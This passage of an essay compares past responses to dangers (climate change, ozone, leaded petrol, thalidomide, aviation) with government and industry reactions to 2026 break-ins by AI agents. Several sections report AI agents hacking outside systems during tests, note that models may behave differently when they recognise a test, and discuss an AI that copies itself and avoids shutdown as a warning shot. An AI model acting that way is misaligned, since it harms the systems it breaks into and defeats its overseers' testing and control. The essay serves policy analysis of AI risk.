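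People can also make the opposite mistake and blame AI for failures it didn't cause. In November 2026, failures at Microsoft, the American aviation authority, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase caused widespread disruption. The US homeland security secretary passed on a contact's suggestion that superintelligent AI might be responsible, though he said he was 98% certain that the incidents were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK reports that investigations pointed to ordinary causes, such as a router installation and a software bug. After a year of real break-ins by AI agents, the suspicion was no longer absurd, and investigators will probably have to spend time ruling out AI in future failures too.

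In a December post quoted by RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, OpenAI wrote that it wants its models to behave as intended in "far more situations than we can ever test". It now uses AI agents to look for misbehaviour in other models, alongside fixed tests and monitoring of real use. What the agents find depends on their methods and access, and it doesn't show how often the problems occur in practice.

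The most recent months are the hardest to judge. If an agent broke into a government database on 15 November and the response was as slow as in the Medicare case, the government would not hear of it until 7 February 2027. If few break-ins are known from the autumn, the corrections of August and September may have worked, or other break-ins may not have been found yet.

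## What do climate change and other past dangers show?

The AI failures of 2025 and 2026 are too recent for anyone to know whether the corrections will last. For older dangers, we can compare when people first had a warning, when they could see the harm and when they acted. Climate change has the longest history of those considered here.

### From Arrhenius to Paris

In 1896, the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide (CO2) in the air would warm the earth by five or six degrees Celsius. He didn't see this as a danger. He expected a large rise to take thousands of years at the rate people were then burning coal, and he later wrote that a warmer climate would be an improvement, especially in cold countries.

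In 1965, a panel of scientific advisers warned President Lyndon Johnson about rising CO2 in the atmosphere. According to the climate scientist Rahmstorf (2015), the panel showed that only about half of the CO2 from fossil fuels stays there. Since the earth was absorbing the rest, natural processes could not be causing the rise. But the advisers couldn't predict how much the planet would warm without better models and faster computers. They suggested studying whether reflective particles spread over the sea could cool the planet, but didn't suggest burning less fossil fuel.

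In the National Academy of Sciences' *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), usually known as the Charney report, a group led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that a doubling of CO2 would cause about 3°C of warming, give or take 1.5°C. The report expected the oceans to absorb much of the heat at first, which would hide some of the change. In the foreword, the National Research Council's Climate Research Board concluded that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late."

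In June 1988, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99% sure the warming already under way was not a natural fluctuation. Governments signed a climate treaty in 1992 that gave rich countries a non-binding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, rich countries accepted binding cuts averaging about 5%, but the United States never ratified it, and China and India had no targets. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country makes a pledge of its own choosing.

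Emissions rose throughout this period. The figures up to 2015 are rounded from the Global Carbon Project's historical record:

| Year | Warning or agreement | CO2 from fossil fuels (billion tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1896 | Arrhenius's calculation | 1.5 |
| 1965 | Presidential science panel | 11 |
| 1979 | Charney report | 20 |
| 1988 | Hansen's testimony | 22 |
| 1992 | First climate treaty | 23 |
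| 1997 | Kyoto Protocol | 24 |
| 2015 | Paris Agreement | 35 |
| 2026 | Newest Global Carbon Budget | 38.2 (projected) |

More than half of all the CO2 that people have ever released by burning fossil fuels has entered the air since Hansen testified.

The figure for 2026, from CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), is 0.4% lower than the year before. Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026) attributes this partly to the war in Iran, which made oil expensive, and quotes a climate scientist who expects emissions to rebound when the oil crisis ends. The Indian Express' *CO2 emissions from fossil fuels projected to decline in 2026* (2026) lists similar small falls in 1974, 1981, 1992, 1998, 2009 and 2020. Each time, a disruption had reduced fuel use, and emissions soon began to rise again.

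### What Exxon's scientists knew

Some of the people best informed about global warming worked for companies that sold fossil fuels. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) checked the forecasts that scientists at Exxon, later ExxonMobil, made or reported between 1977 and 2003. It reports that 63 to 83% of them were accurate. On average, they predicted 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade, which agreed with the forecasts of academic and government scientists. Fortune (2023) reported that one projection from 1985 scored 99% on a test of how well it matched later temperatures.

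Rahmstorf and colleagues noted in a summary of the work that Exxon's scientists also correctly dismissed the idea of a coming ice age and correctly predicted when human-caused warming would first be detectable. But in the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), Geoffrey Supran accused the company of publicly exaggerating uncertainties, criticising climate models and pretending not to know when the warming would be detectable. ExxonMobil denies that it misled anyone.

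Exxon's climate forecasts were about as good as public ones, so governments could have acted without seeing the company's files. The doubt Exxon expressed in public mattered more than what it knew privately, because it made it easier for politicians and voters to believe that scientists disagreed.

### Why the response was slow

Cutting emissions costs money now and prevents damage mostly later. Economists compare the two by discounting, which means counting a future dollar as worth less than a present one. At a discount rate of 5% a year, $1 billion of damage in 50 years counts as only $87 million today. At 1.5%, it counts as $475 million. People who agree on all the science may therefore still disagree about whether a precaution is worth the money.

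Burning fuel also often harms people other than those who benefit from it. Suppose a country could prevent $5 billion of damage worldwide by spending $1 billion on cutting emissions. If a tenth of that damage would have fallen on the country itself, it would save only $0.5 billion and lose money overall, even though the world would gain $4 billion. Each country therefore has a reason to wait for others to act, which is why an agreement between them is important.

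Organised doubt and political polarisation made agreement on climate change harder. In 1988, George H. W. Bush, a Republican, campaigned for president on a promise to fight the greenhouse effect. Over the following decades, Americans' views on climate change increasingly followed their party. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a LessWrong post, treats this as a warning for people who worry about AI. It claims that half of the public became more sceptical as the evidence and expert opinion converged. It attributes this to a tendency to adopt the beliefs of friends and allies, and argues that forceful, detailed arguments can make things worse.

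Finally, the climate responds slowly. Drivers can't feel how their driving affects the weather, whereas a smoker who coughs every morning has some reason to suspect cigarettes. Power stations and cars also last for decades, so they can keep emitting CO2 after a government changes its policy. According to the Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), every five years of CO2 emissions at the current rate add about 0.1°C to peak warming.

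### What the response has achieved

The response has still prevented some warming. In 2015, experts expected national pledges to lead to 3 to 3.5°C of warming by the end of the century, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's *The world is likely to exceed a key global warming target soon* (2025). By November 2025, that projection was 2.3 to 2.5°C. In October 2026, it rose to 2.6°C, or 2.8°C if countries only continue their current policies. Geo News' *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) attributes the increase to the United States leaving the Paris Agreement and researchers revising past emissions upwards.

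Much of the improvement came from making clean energy cheaper. Germany began paying generous prices for solar electricity in 2000, Chinese factories expanded to meet the demand, and the cost of panels fell sharply. According to Hindustan Times' *If current policies continue, warming could reach 2.8°C within this century* (2026), UN climate chief Simon Stiell said that solar power had grown seven times faster than people expected a decade ago and that renewables were now the cheapest new source of electricity in most of the world. CSIRO counts 40 economies that grew between 2016 and 2025 while significantly reducing their fossil emissions, up from 22 in the previous decade.

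But in September 2026, UNEP announced that the world has missed its chance to stay within 1.5°C, Health Policy Watch reported. The best remaining plan is itself a kind of see-and-respond. Temperatures would rise to about 1.7 or 1.8°C around mid-century, and people would then bring them back to 1.5°C by removing roughly 320 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air. This is about eight years' worth of emissions, and nobody knows whether removal on that scale is possible. UNEP gives the plan only about a 50% chance of returning temperatures to 1.5°C by 2100, even with very rapid emissions cuts. If it succeeds, some of the damage to ice sheets and coral reefs may still be permanent.

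Climate change is therefore evidence that neither foresight nor visible harm is enough to ensure that a danger is corrected. Governments had Charney's estimate in 1979, yet annual emissions have nearly doubled since then and remain close to their record after years of deadly heatwaves, floods and fires. Anyone who expects a frightening AI failure to make governments act has to explain why it would be more effective than those disasters were.

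Climate damage is slow, spread around the world and often hard to blame on anyone, whereas an AI failure might be sudden and have an obvious culprit. Other past dangers were sudden and had an obvious culprit, and people dealt with some of them much faster than they have dealt with climate change.

### Ozone: a warning people acted on

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects the earth from ultraviolet light. CFCs are stable near the ground, but sunlight high in the atmosphere breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules because it comes out of each reaction unchanged.

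Before anyone had seen any damage, many Americans stopped buying the sprays, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most of them. Then interest faded. New calculations suggested smaller losses, and the chemical company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, cut back its search for substitutes.

In May 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic base had fallen by about 40% since the mid-1970s. A NASA satellite had measured the same low values, but its software had flagged them as likely errors, and NASA's scientists were still checking whether they were real when the British findings were published.

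In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve production of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. They signed it before scientists had proved that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. That evidence came from research flights that were still under way at the time. Governments later agreed to phase out CFCs completely.

Supporters of see-and-respond can fairly claim the Montreal Protocol as a success, since the ozone hole alarmed people and governments responded within about two years. But they acted quickly partly because chemists had been studying the problem for a decade. Without Molina and Rowland's theory that CFCs destroy ozone, the British measurements of the hole would have been a mystery, and governments might have spent years finding out which chemicals to ban.

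Stopping was also relatively cheap. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has pointed out that American officials expected the benefits to the United States alone, mainly fewer skin cancers, to be far greater than the costs. In the earlier example, this would be like a country spending $1 billion and getting much more back, so it would have no reason to wait for others. DuPont could also make money from substitutes, especially if a treaty stopped its competitors from selling the old product.

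The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs stay in the air for decades. According to a 2022 UN assessment, ozone over Antarctica should return to its 1980 level around 2066. That will be too late for people who get skin cancer in the meantime because of the ozone loss.

### Leaded petrol: a century to withdraw one product

In 1921, engineers at General Motors found that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking. Doctors had known for centuries that lead is poisonous. In October 1924, five workers at a New Jersey refinery died after making the additive, and several cities and states banned it.

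The companies suspended sales, and the American surgeon general called a conference in May 1925. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that poisoning from exhaust fumes would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed the danger. But after a study of only a few months, a government committee found no good grounds for a ban. It recommended further research but left most of it to the industry, and sales resumed.

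Henderson was right. The workers' deaths were obvious, but the fumes also slightly reduced the intelligence of millions of children, and no parent could tell that their child would have done better at school without the lead. In 1979, the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman published a study showing that children with more lead in their teeth scored lower on intelligence tests. By then Americans had been burning leaded petrol for more than 50 years.

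Even leaded petrol was withdrawn partly for a reason unrelated to lead poisoning. From 1975, American carmakers fitted catalytic converters to reduce other pollutants, and lead ruined the converters, so the new cars needed unleaded petrol. Lead levels in children's blood fell soon after lead was removed from petrol. But poorer countries kept using leaded petrol, and the last petrol stations selling it for cars, in Algeria, stopped only in July 2021.

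Correction took 96 years from Henderson's warning, although only a few companies made the additive and engineers knew of other ways to prevent knocking, such as adding alcohol. Having few producers and an available substitute doesn't ensure quick correction if the harm is hard to see and the producers pay for most of the research.

### Thalidomide: stopping a drug before knowing the danger

The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in October 1957. Many pregnant women took it for morning sickness, and it harmed about 10,000 children. In November 1961, the paediatrician Widukind Lenz warned the company that the drug was probably causing babies to be born with severely shortened limbs. Grünenthal withdrew it in West Germany within two weeks, but it stayed on sale in Canada until the following March.

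Noticing the harm took almost all of the response time. Babies whose mothers took thalidomide early in pregnancy were born months later, in different hospitals, and each doctor might see only one or two. Lenz could trace the cause because the defect was normally extremely rare. If the drug had made a common illness slightly more common, he would probably have needed much longer.

The United States largely escaped the thalidomide disaster because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had refused since 1960 to approve the drug. She thought the company's evidence was poor, and later worried about reports of nerve damage in adults, but she didn't know that the drug caused birth defects. Her refusal is an important exception to Wildavsky's view that prevention works best when people know what they are preventing, because she only had to know that the company hadn't shown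 the drug to be safe.

In 1962, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs worked, and strengthened the safety rules. Other countries also introduced stricter testing and systems for reporting side effects. These rules sometimes delay good drugs, as Wildavsky complained. But regulators have options between a ban and unlimited sale. They can let a company give a drug to a few dozen volunteers, then hundreds of patients, then thousands, and can stop the trials at any stage.

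### Aviation: learning from wreckage

Aviation is a good example of people learning from disasters. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a colleague estimated that an airline passenger's chance of being killed fell from about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

The Comet, the first jet airliner, shows how investigators achieved this and how engineers can fail to. In January 1954, a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline grounded its Comets while engineers changed every part they thought might have caused the crash. Flights resumed in March, although nobody knew the cause. Sixteen days later, a second Comet broke up, killing 21 people.

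Investigators then put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside to simulate flights. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, the metal cracked at the corner of an opening. Repeated stretching had weakened it, a problem the engineers' modifications hadn't addressed. OpenAI's repair of its software store in July 2026 failed in a similar way.

Airlines and governments have built a system for learning from failures. Aircraft carry recorders that survive crashes, investigators look for causes rather than people to punish, and pilots can report near misses confidentially. One airline's accident leads to repairs to other airlines' planes.

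Even this system can respond too slowly. In October 2018, a new Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after its software repeatedly pushed the nose down. American regulators estimated that, without a fix, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. They warned pilots and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Less than five months later, another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia. The two crashes killed 346 people. The regulators knew about the fault and could have grounded the planes after the first crash, but they misjudged how long they could wait.

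### Where AI resembles these dangers

| Danger | How clear was the cause? | How many producers? | Were there substitutes? | How costly was stopping? | Can people undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Clear to most scientists by the 1990s, but politically disputed | Companies in every country | Few at first, now cheap for electricity | Very high, but falling | Some of the warming, at great expense |
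| Ozone loss | Theory in 1974, strong proof from 1987 | A few large companies | Yes, within years | Low compared with the benefits | The ozone layer, over about 80 years |
| Leaded petrol | Obvious for workers, hidden for children | A few additive makers, many refiners | Yes, from the start | Moderate | Blood lead falls, but lost intelligence doesn't return |
| Thalidomide | Clear after four years | One main company and its partners | Yes, other sedatives | Low | No, but withdrawal prevents new cases |
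| Air crashes | Usually clear after an investigation | A few aircraft makers | Yes, other aircraft | High for one firm, low for society | No, but repairs protect later flights |

AI has some of the features that made the ozone problem manageable. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so a government or treaty would have to deal with far fewer producers than with fossil fuels. But CFCs were replaceable, because DuPont's customers just needed something that kept refrigerators cold. People who want an AI that can run a laboratory or write complicated software want the ability itself, and that ability may be what makes the AI dangerous. A narrower program can sometimes do the job, but general ability has no obvious substitute.

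Feedback on AI can also be quick, as in aviation. A company can record everything an agent does, replay the situation with a corrected model and send the correction to every copy it runs within hours, which no aircraft maker can do. But an AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas the Comet's metal cracked in the test tank just as it had in the air. Drug trials also have this advantage over AI tests, since a drug such as thalidomide can't detect a trial and change its effects.

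Competition and profit make AI more like fossil fuels. If one company pauses to investigate a warning, it bears the whole cost, while its competitors share the benefit and may take its customers. Countries are also tempted not to pause if they think leading in AI will make them rich or powerful. But a developer that expected its own model to cause a worldwide disaster would have a stronger reason to stop than an oil company with a small share of the world's climate damage, because the developer would be among the victims. This helps only if the developer believes the warning, and it has a strong financial incentive not to.

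Gradual harm from AI might resemble the harm from leaded petrol, because nobody could point to the day it happened and AI companies hold much of the evidence. A chemical company at Minamata in Japan went further than delaying research. Irish Environment recounts that the chief doctor at the company's hospital found that its wastewater was causing mercury poisoning, and that the company suppressed his results and kept polluting the bay.

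AI risks are also harder to measure. Chatonsky (2026), in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, points out that climate scientists have thermometers, satellites and ice cores, while nobody can reliably measure whether a highly capable AI system has the aims its makers intended. Chatonsky, who invests in AI companies and advises them, wants an international scientific panel on AI like the one on climate change. Such a panel could help governments agree on the facts, but better facts alone probably won't be enough. Emissions have risen by more than 70% since governments set up the climate panel in 1988.

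### How often are warnings right?

These cases may make early warnings look more reliable than they are, because histories rarely cover disasters that didn't happen. Suppose scientists give 100 warnings, 20 of them are right, and governments ignore them all. Someone who later studies the 20 disasters will find an early warning before every one and may conclude that governments should always listen, even though the other 80 warnings were wrong.

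The best-known collection of such cases is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). It examines when people first had warnings about hazards such as asbestos and CFCs, what they did about them and what losses the delay caused. Every danger it covers turned out to be real. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the agency also looked for cases where precautions turned out to be unnecessary, but found none convincing enough to include.

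A second volume in 2013 tried to fill this gap. In it, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* collected 88 cases that somebody had called needless regulation, many of them from a few critics, including Wildavsky. Hansen and Tickner accepted only four as needless: a mass vaccination against swine flu, warning labels on saccharin, restrictions on food irradiation, and a decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and another third were still undecided. They concluded that the fear of false alarms is misplaced.

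The count depends heavily on how "false alarm" is defined. A case qualified only if regulators had acted and scientists were later at least 67% confident that the risk didn't exist. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism was wrong, but it didn't count because no regulator had restricted the vaccine. Undecided cases didn't count either. So the result shows that regulators seldom act on dangers that science later clearly rules out, not that 84 of the 88 warnings were right.

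Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier version of the study on these grounds, arguing that its criteria could label even nonexistent risks as real, for example by treating a regulator's deliberately cautious assumptions as true. Whether acid rain counts as a real risk depends on which harm was predicted. Wildavsky thought it was little or no threat to American forests. A government review in 1996 found that most forests were not known to be suffering, but that high-altitude spruce and fir in the east were. Hansen and Tickner reasonably counted it as a real risk, but someone who had predicted the death of whole forests would have been wrong.

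People who dislike regulation can also pick cases that suit their view. PJ Media's *Past Alarmism and the Future of Manmade Global Warming* (2011), an opinion article by a climate sceptic, cites a study of 26 past alarms that the study's researchers considered similar to global warming. Supposedly, all 26 were false or led to remedies worse than the problem. One was about the pesticide DDT, but other researchers consider that alarm at least partly justified.

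The sociologist Allan Mazur made a fairer count. He used 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971, which another researcher had chosen before anyone knew how most would turn out. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reports that 18 of the warnings were right and 13 were wrong. Warnings were more often right if they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution, and less often right if people were already worried about similar dangers. The amount of newspaper exaggeration was unrelated to whether a warning was right.

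Mazur's clues are mixed for AI. Many warnings come from respected researchers, some of whom build the systems, but they come when people are also hearing many other warnings about AI. His 58% figure suggests that dismissing all scientists' warnings and accepting them all would both be mistakes, but it doesn't estimate the chance that any particular warning about AI is right.

Successful precautions can also look like false alarms afterwards. Before 2000, programmers repaired a lot of software that stored years as two digits and might have treated 2000 as 1900. Very little went wrong, and people still argue about whether the repairs worked or the danger had been exaggerated. If AI companies prevent a disaster, critics may say it was never going to happen.

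The swine flu case shows that responding to a false alarm can cause harm. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at an American army base caught a new strain that resembled the 1918 flu, which had killed tens of millions of people. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people got the vaccine, but the epidemic never came, and the vaccination programme led to some deaths.

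A government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the signs of an epidemic were clearer. Some officials thought distribution would then take too long. That worry was reasonable, since in the 1957 epidemic people had received only about a quarter of the doses before the worst outbreaks began. But the officials never discussed the idea properly at their main meeting. With a stockpile, the government would still have paid for vaccine it didn't need, but far fewer people would have faced the risk of an injection against a disease that never spread.

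## Have visible AI failures led governments to act?

Some people who doubt that governments will prevent AI harm in advance still expect them to act after a frightening failure. Thalidomide led to a stricter American drug law within a year, and the discovery of the ozone hole helped bring about a treaty within about two years. An AI failure might do the same. Others expect people to explain such a failure away, adopt a poor rule, or race to build better AI.

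### The dispute over warning shots

*Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that many policymakers distrust regulation based on predictions. It adds that a real incident could let them discuss measures that now look politically impossible, such as pauses, limits on deployment or compulsory oversight.

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) doubted that any event would convince everyone that it was time to act on AI risk. He described a 1968 experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. If students in groups of three had behaved as they would alone, at least one would have responded about 98% of the time, but only three of the eight groups did. Each student tried to look calm while checking whether the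 others were worried, so each saw two people who looked calm.

Yudkowsky expected signs of approaching AGI to resemble smoke under a door more than a fire alarm. Smoke is stronger evidence of fire, because most alarms are false, but it is "always going to be arguable". When an alarm sounds, everybody hears it and knows that the others hear it too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

His essay is about whether people will know that AGI is near, not whether AI failures will lead to laws. A legislature needs only a majority, so it can act while many people still disagree. But officials can also disagree about what a failure shows. One might see the attack on Hugging Face as a lapse in one company's security and want better security, while another might see it as evidence that developers can't control their agents and perhaps want to halt AI development.

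People also start from very different estimates of the danger. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a LessWrong post from 2024, cites a study that brought together people who disagreed about AI risk. Their most important disagreement was over whether testers would find an AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Finding one would have raised the sceptics' estimate of the chance of doom only from 0.1% to 1%.

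The discovery would have raised the sceptics' estimate tenfold, so they weren't ignoring the evidence. Someone who started at 20% and gave the discovery the same weight would end at about 71%. The same event could therefore persuade one official to stop AI development and leave another thinking a catastrophe was very unlikely.

*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that a disaster works as a warning only if people already understand what it would mean. In *Will there be warning shots?*, another online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares call it a fantasy that a large enough shock will make the world respond sensibly. They think people may respond half-heartedly or make things worse, and compare this to the COVID-19 response. The pandemic caused 15 to 35 million extra deaths, according to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 LessWrong post, but governments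 have since done surprisingly little to prepare for the next one.

The 2026 post lists eight conditions for a successful warning shot. The failure must be likely, come early enough, make a strong impression, happen suddenly and surprise people. People must also blame AI for it and turn against further AI development, and somebody must have a workable policy ready.

If a failure had an 80% chance of meeting each condition, and the conditions were independent, it would meet all eight only about 17% of the time. With ten such failures, the chance that at least one would meet all eight is about 84%. This is a fair reason for hope, since AI will probably fail in public many times. According to the post, however, people may get used to a series of gradually worsening incidents, in which case the tenth failure would have a smaller chance than the first.

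### Reactions to the break-ins

The break-ins of 2026 met some of these conditions. They were sudden, and once the companies disclosed them, few people could doubt that AI was responsible. But they hardly affected daily life.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* shows why public disruption matters by comparing earlier cyberattacks. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut down the pipeline, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House became involved. Hackers who attacked Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016 used more sophisticated methods, but they cut off the electricity only briefly and made little lasting impression outside the security community. For most people, the attack on Hugging Face was more like the Ukrainian attacks, since it caused no queues or blackouts.

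People in the industry were among the first to respond. On 28 July, AI company employees published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and on 12 September Amodei called on developers to slow down. A US senator opened an inquiry into OpenAI, and Australia's parliament held a hearing.

The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that plaintiffs have filed antitrust suits over AI companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development. Companies that want to slow down together may therefore need a law that permits it.

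On 29 September, President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor would assess the controls, and an independent committee of each company's board would oversee them. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the companies are also supposed to make sure their systems don't unintentionally hack others, which looks like a response to the break-ins.

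Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. If a company can choose its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient, since the company could hire someone else. On legislation, the accord says only that it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time".

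Trump had also refused to put "brakes" on AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president, at the signing, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

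Joe Biden obtained voluntary safety promises from AI companies in July and September 2023, before these break-ins. Three years later, the White House was still relying on voluntary promises. On 4 October 2026, Trump announced a group of senior officials, the Super Intelligence Force, to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. The report could recommend stronger rules, but Trump said the group's purpose was to keep America ahead in AI.

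### What was already under way

Several measures that look like responses to the Hugging Face attack began before the attack or before OpenAI disclosed its role in it. On 6 July, five days before the attack began, Illinois's governor signed a law requiring safety audits. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into AI companies reportedly started before OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary system for government experts to examine the most capable models before their release. Crowell & Moring think he was reacting to the models' hacking abilities. If so, he acted on a warning about what AI could do.

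The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, the leading AI safety bill in the House of Representatives, were already working on AI legislation before the attack. On 4 June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft AI bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), they introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, so the timing could wrongly suggest that the disclosure prompted the bill.

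The act would require the largest developers to report incidents and submit to outside audits. The attack may have helped the act gain support in committee, but it did not quickly become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September.

Other proposals are more clearly linked to the break-ins. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two bills that would let people sue the operators and developers of AI agents over hacking, and a Stop Rogue AI Act that would set standards for using agents securely. On 19 November, Trahan outlined a stronger version of the FRONTIER Act. It would let stricter state laws stand, whereas the original would have stopped states from adding their own duties on audits, transparency and incident reporting. The new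 version would also require more incident reporting, but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by 2 December, as Keith (2026) noted in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The strongest legal response to the break-ins was California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed nearly four months after the company's disclosure. A court could order OpenAI to change its practices under existing law, but the order would not directly bind OpenAI's competitors.

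| American measure | Did it begin before OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government review of new models | Yes, in June | Voluntary |
| Illinois audit law | Yes, signed on 6 July | Binding in Illinois |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Reportedly yes | No outcome announced |
| FRONTIER Act | An earlier draft bill did | Not passed, and under revision |
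| White House accord | No | Voluntary |
| California's lawsuit | No | Awaiting a court's decision |

The November elections may change this. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures restricting data centres. But the poll question combined AI and data centres, so the result doesn't distinguish voters angry about data centres' electricity use from those frightened by rogue agents.

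Even with their new majorities, Democrats can't override a Trump veto by themselves, because that takes two-thirds of each house. If everyone voted, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to join them.

The administration has also opposed state laws. In February 2026, it told Utah's senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back. If the White House drops its objections, that would be some evidence that the year's failures changed its mind.

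### Agreements with China

In September, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to start a dialogue on AI and set up a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two governments also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

A warning channel could prevent one government from blaming another for a rogue AI's attack, but only if the government giving the warning knows what happened. The US could hardly have explained the Hugging Face attack to China before OpenAI had recognised the agents as its own.

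Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. The next day, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him but mentions no signed text or way to check compliance. The new promise extends a statement that Biden and Xi made in November 2024, before the failures of 2026, that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

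The US government moved faster on computer chips. On 29 October, The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a businesswoman close to Nvidia's chief executive was a Chinese intelligence asset. Eighteen days later, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. Officials may have been preparing the rule before the scandal, but it still shows that the administration could impose binding rules on AI when it thought China could gain an advantage.

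Bessent also argued that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American companies to keep their lead. This fits the prediction in *Warning shots for AI existential risk* that people will often treat AI-enabled attacks as a reason to build more AI for defence. Companies do need good tools to find weaknesses before attackers do, but those tools won't necessarily help a developer control its own agents.

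### Europe's slow law and quick ban

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT was released, so lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, during negotiations. The Commission gained the power to enforce those rules in August 2026, more than five years after the proposal.

Other parts of the act will apply later. Developers of some high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, were due to meet new duties from August 2026, but the EU postponed these to December 2027, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Duties for AI built into certain regulated products now start in August 2028. The amendments took effect on 27 July, just after the Hugging Face attack, but negotiators had settled the terms before it, so the delay doesn't show that Europe ignored the attack.

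The act also generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and at least one of the models was unreleased, so the act may not have helped much.

The same amendments contained a much faster response to a different harm. They banned AI systems for making sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, about 11 months after X users began using Grok to undress people in photographs.

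The order of events suggests that the Grok scandal mattered. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, a month before the scandal, didn't include such a ban. The European Parliament and national governments added it during the negotiations that followed. The scandal probably brought a ban forward and may have made it stricter, but the EU was already worried about these images. A 2024 directive had required member states to make sharing them a crime. The United States had also acted before the scandal, with a 2025 law that requires websites to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid complaint.

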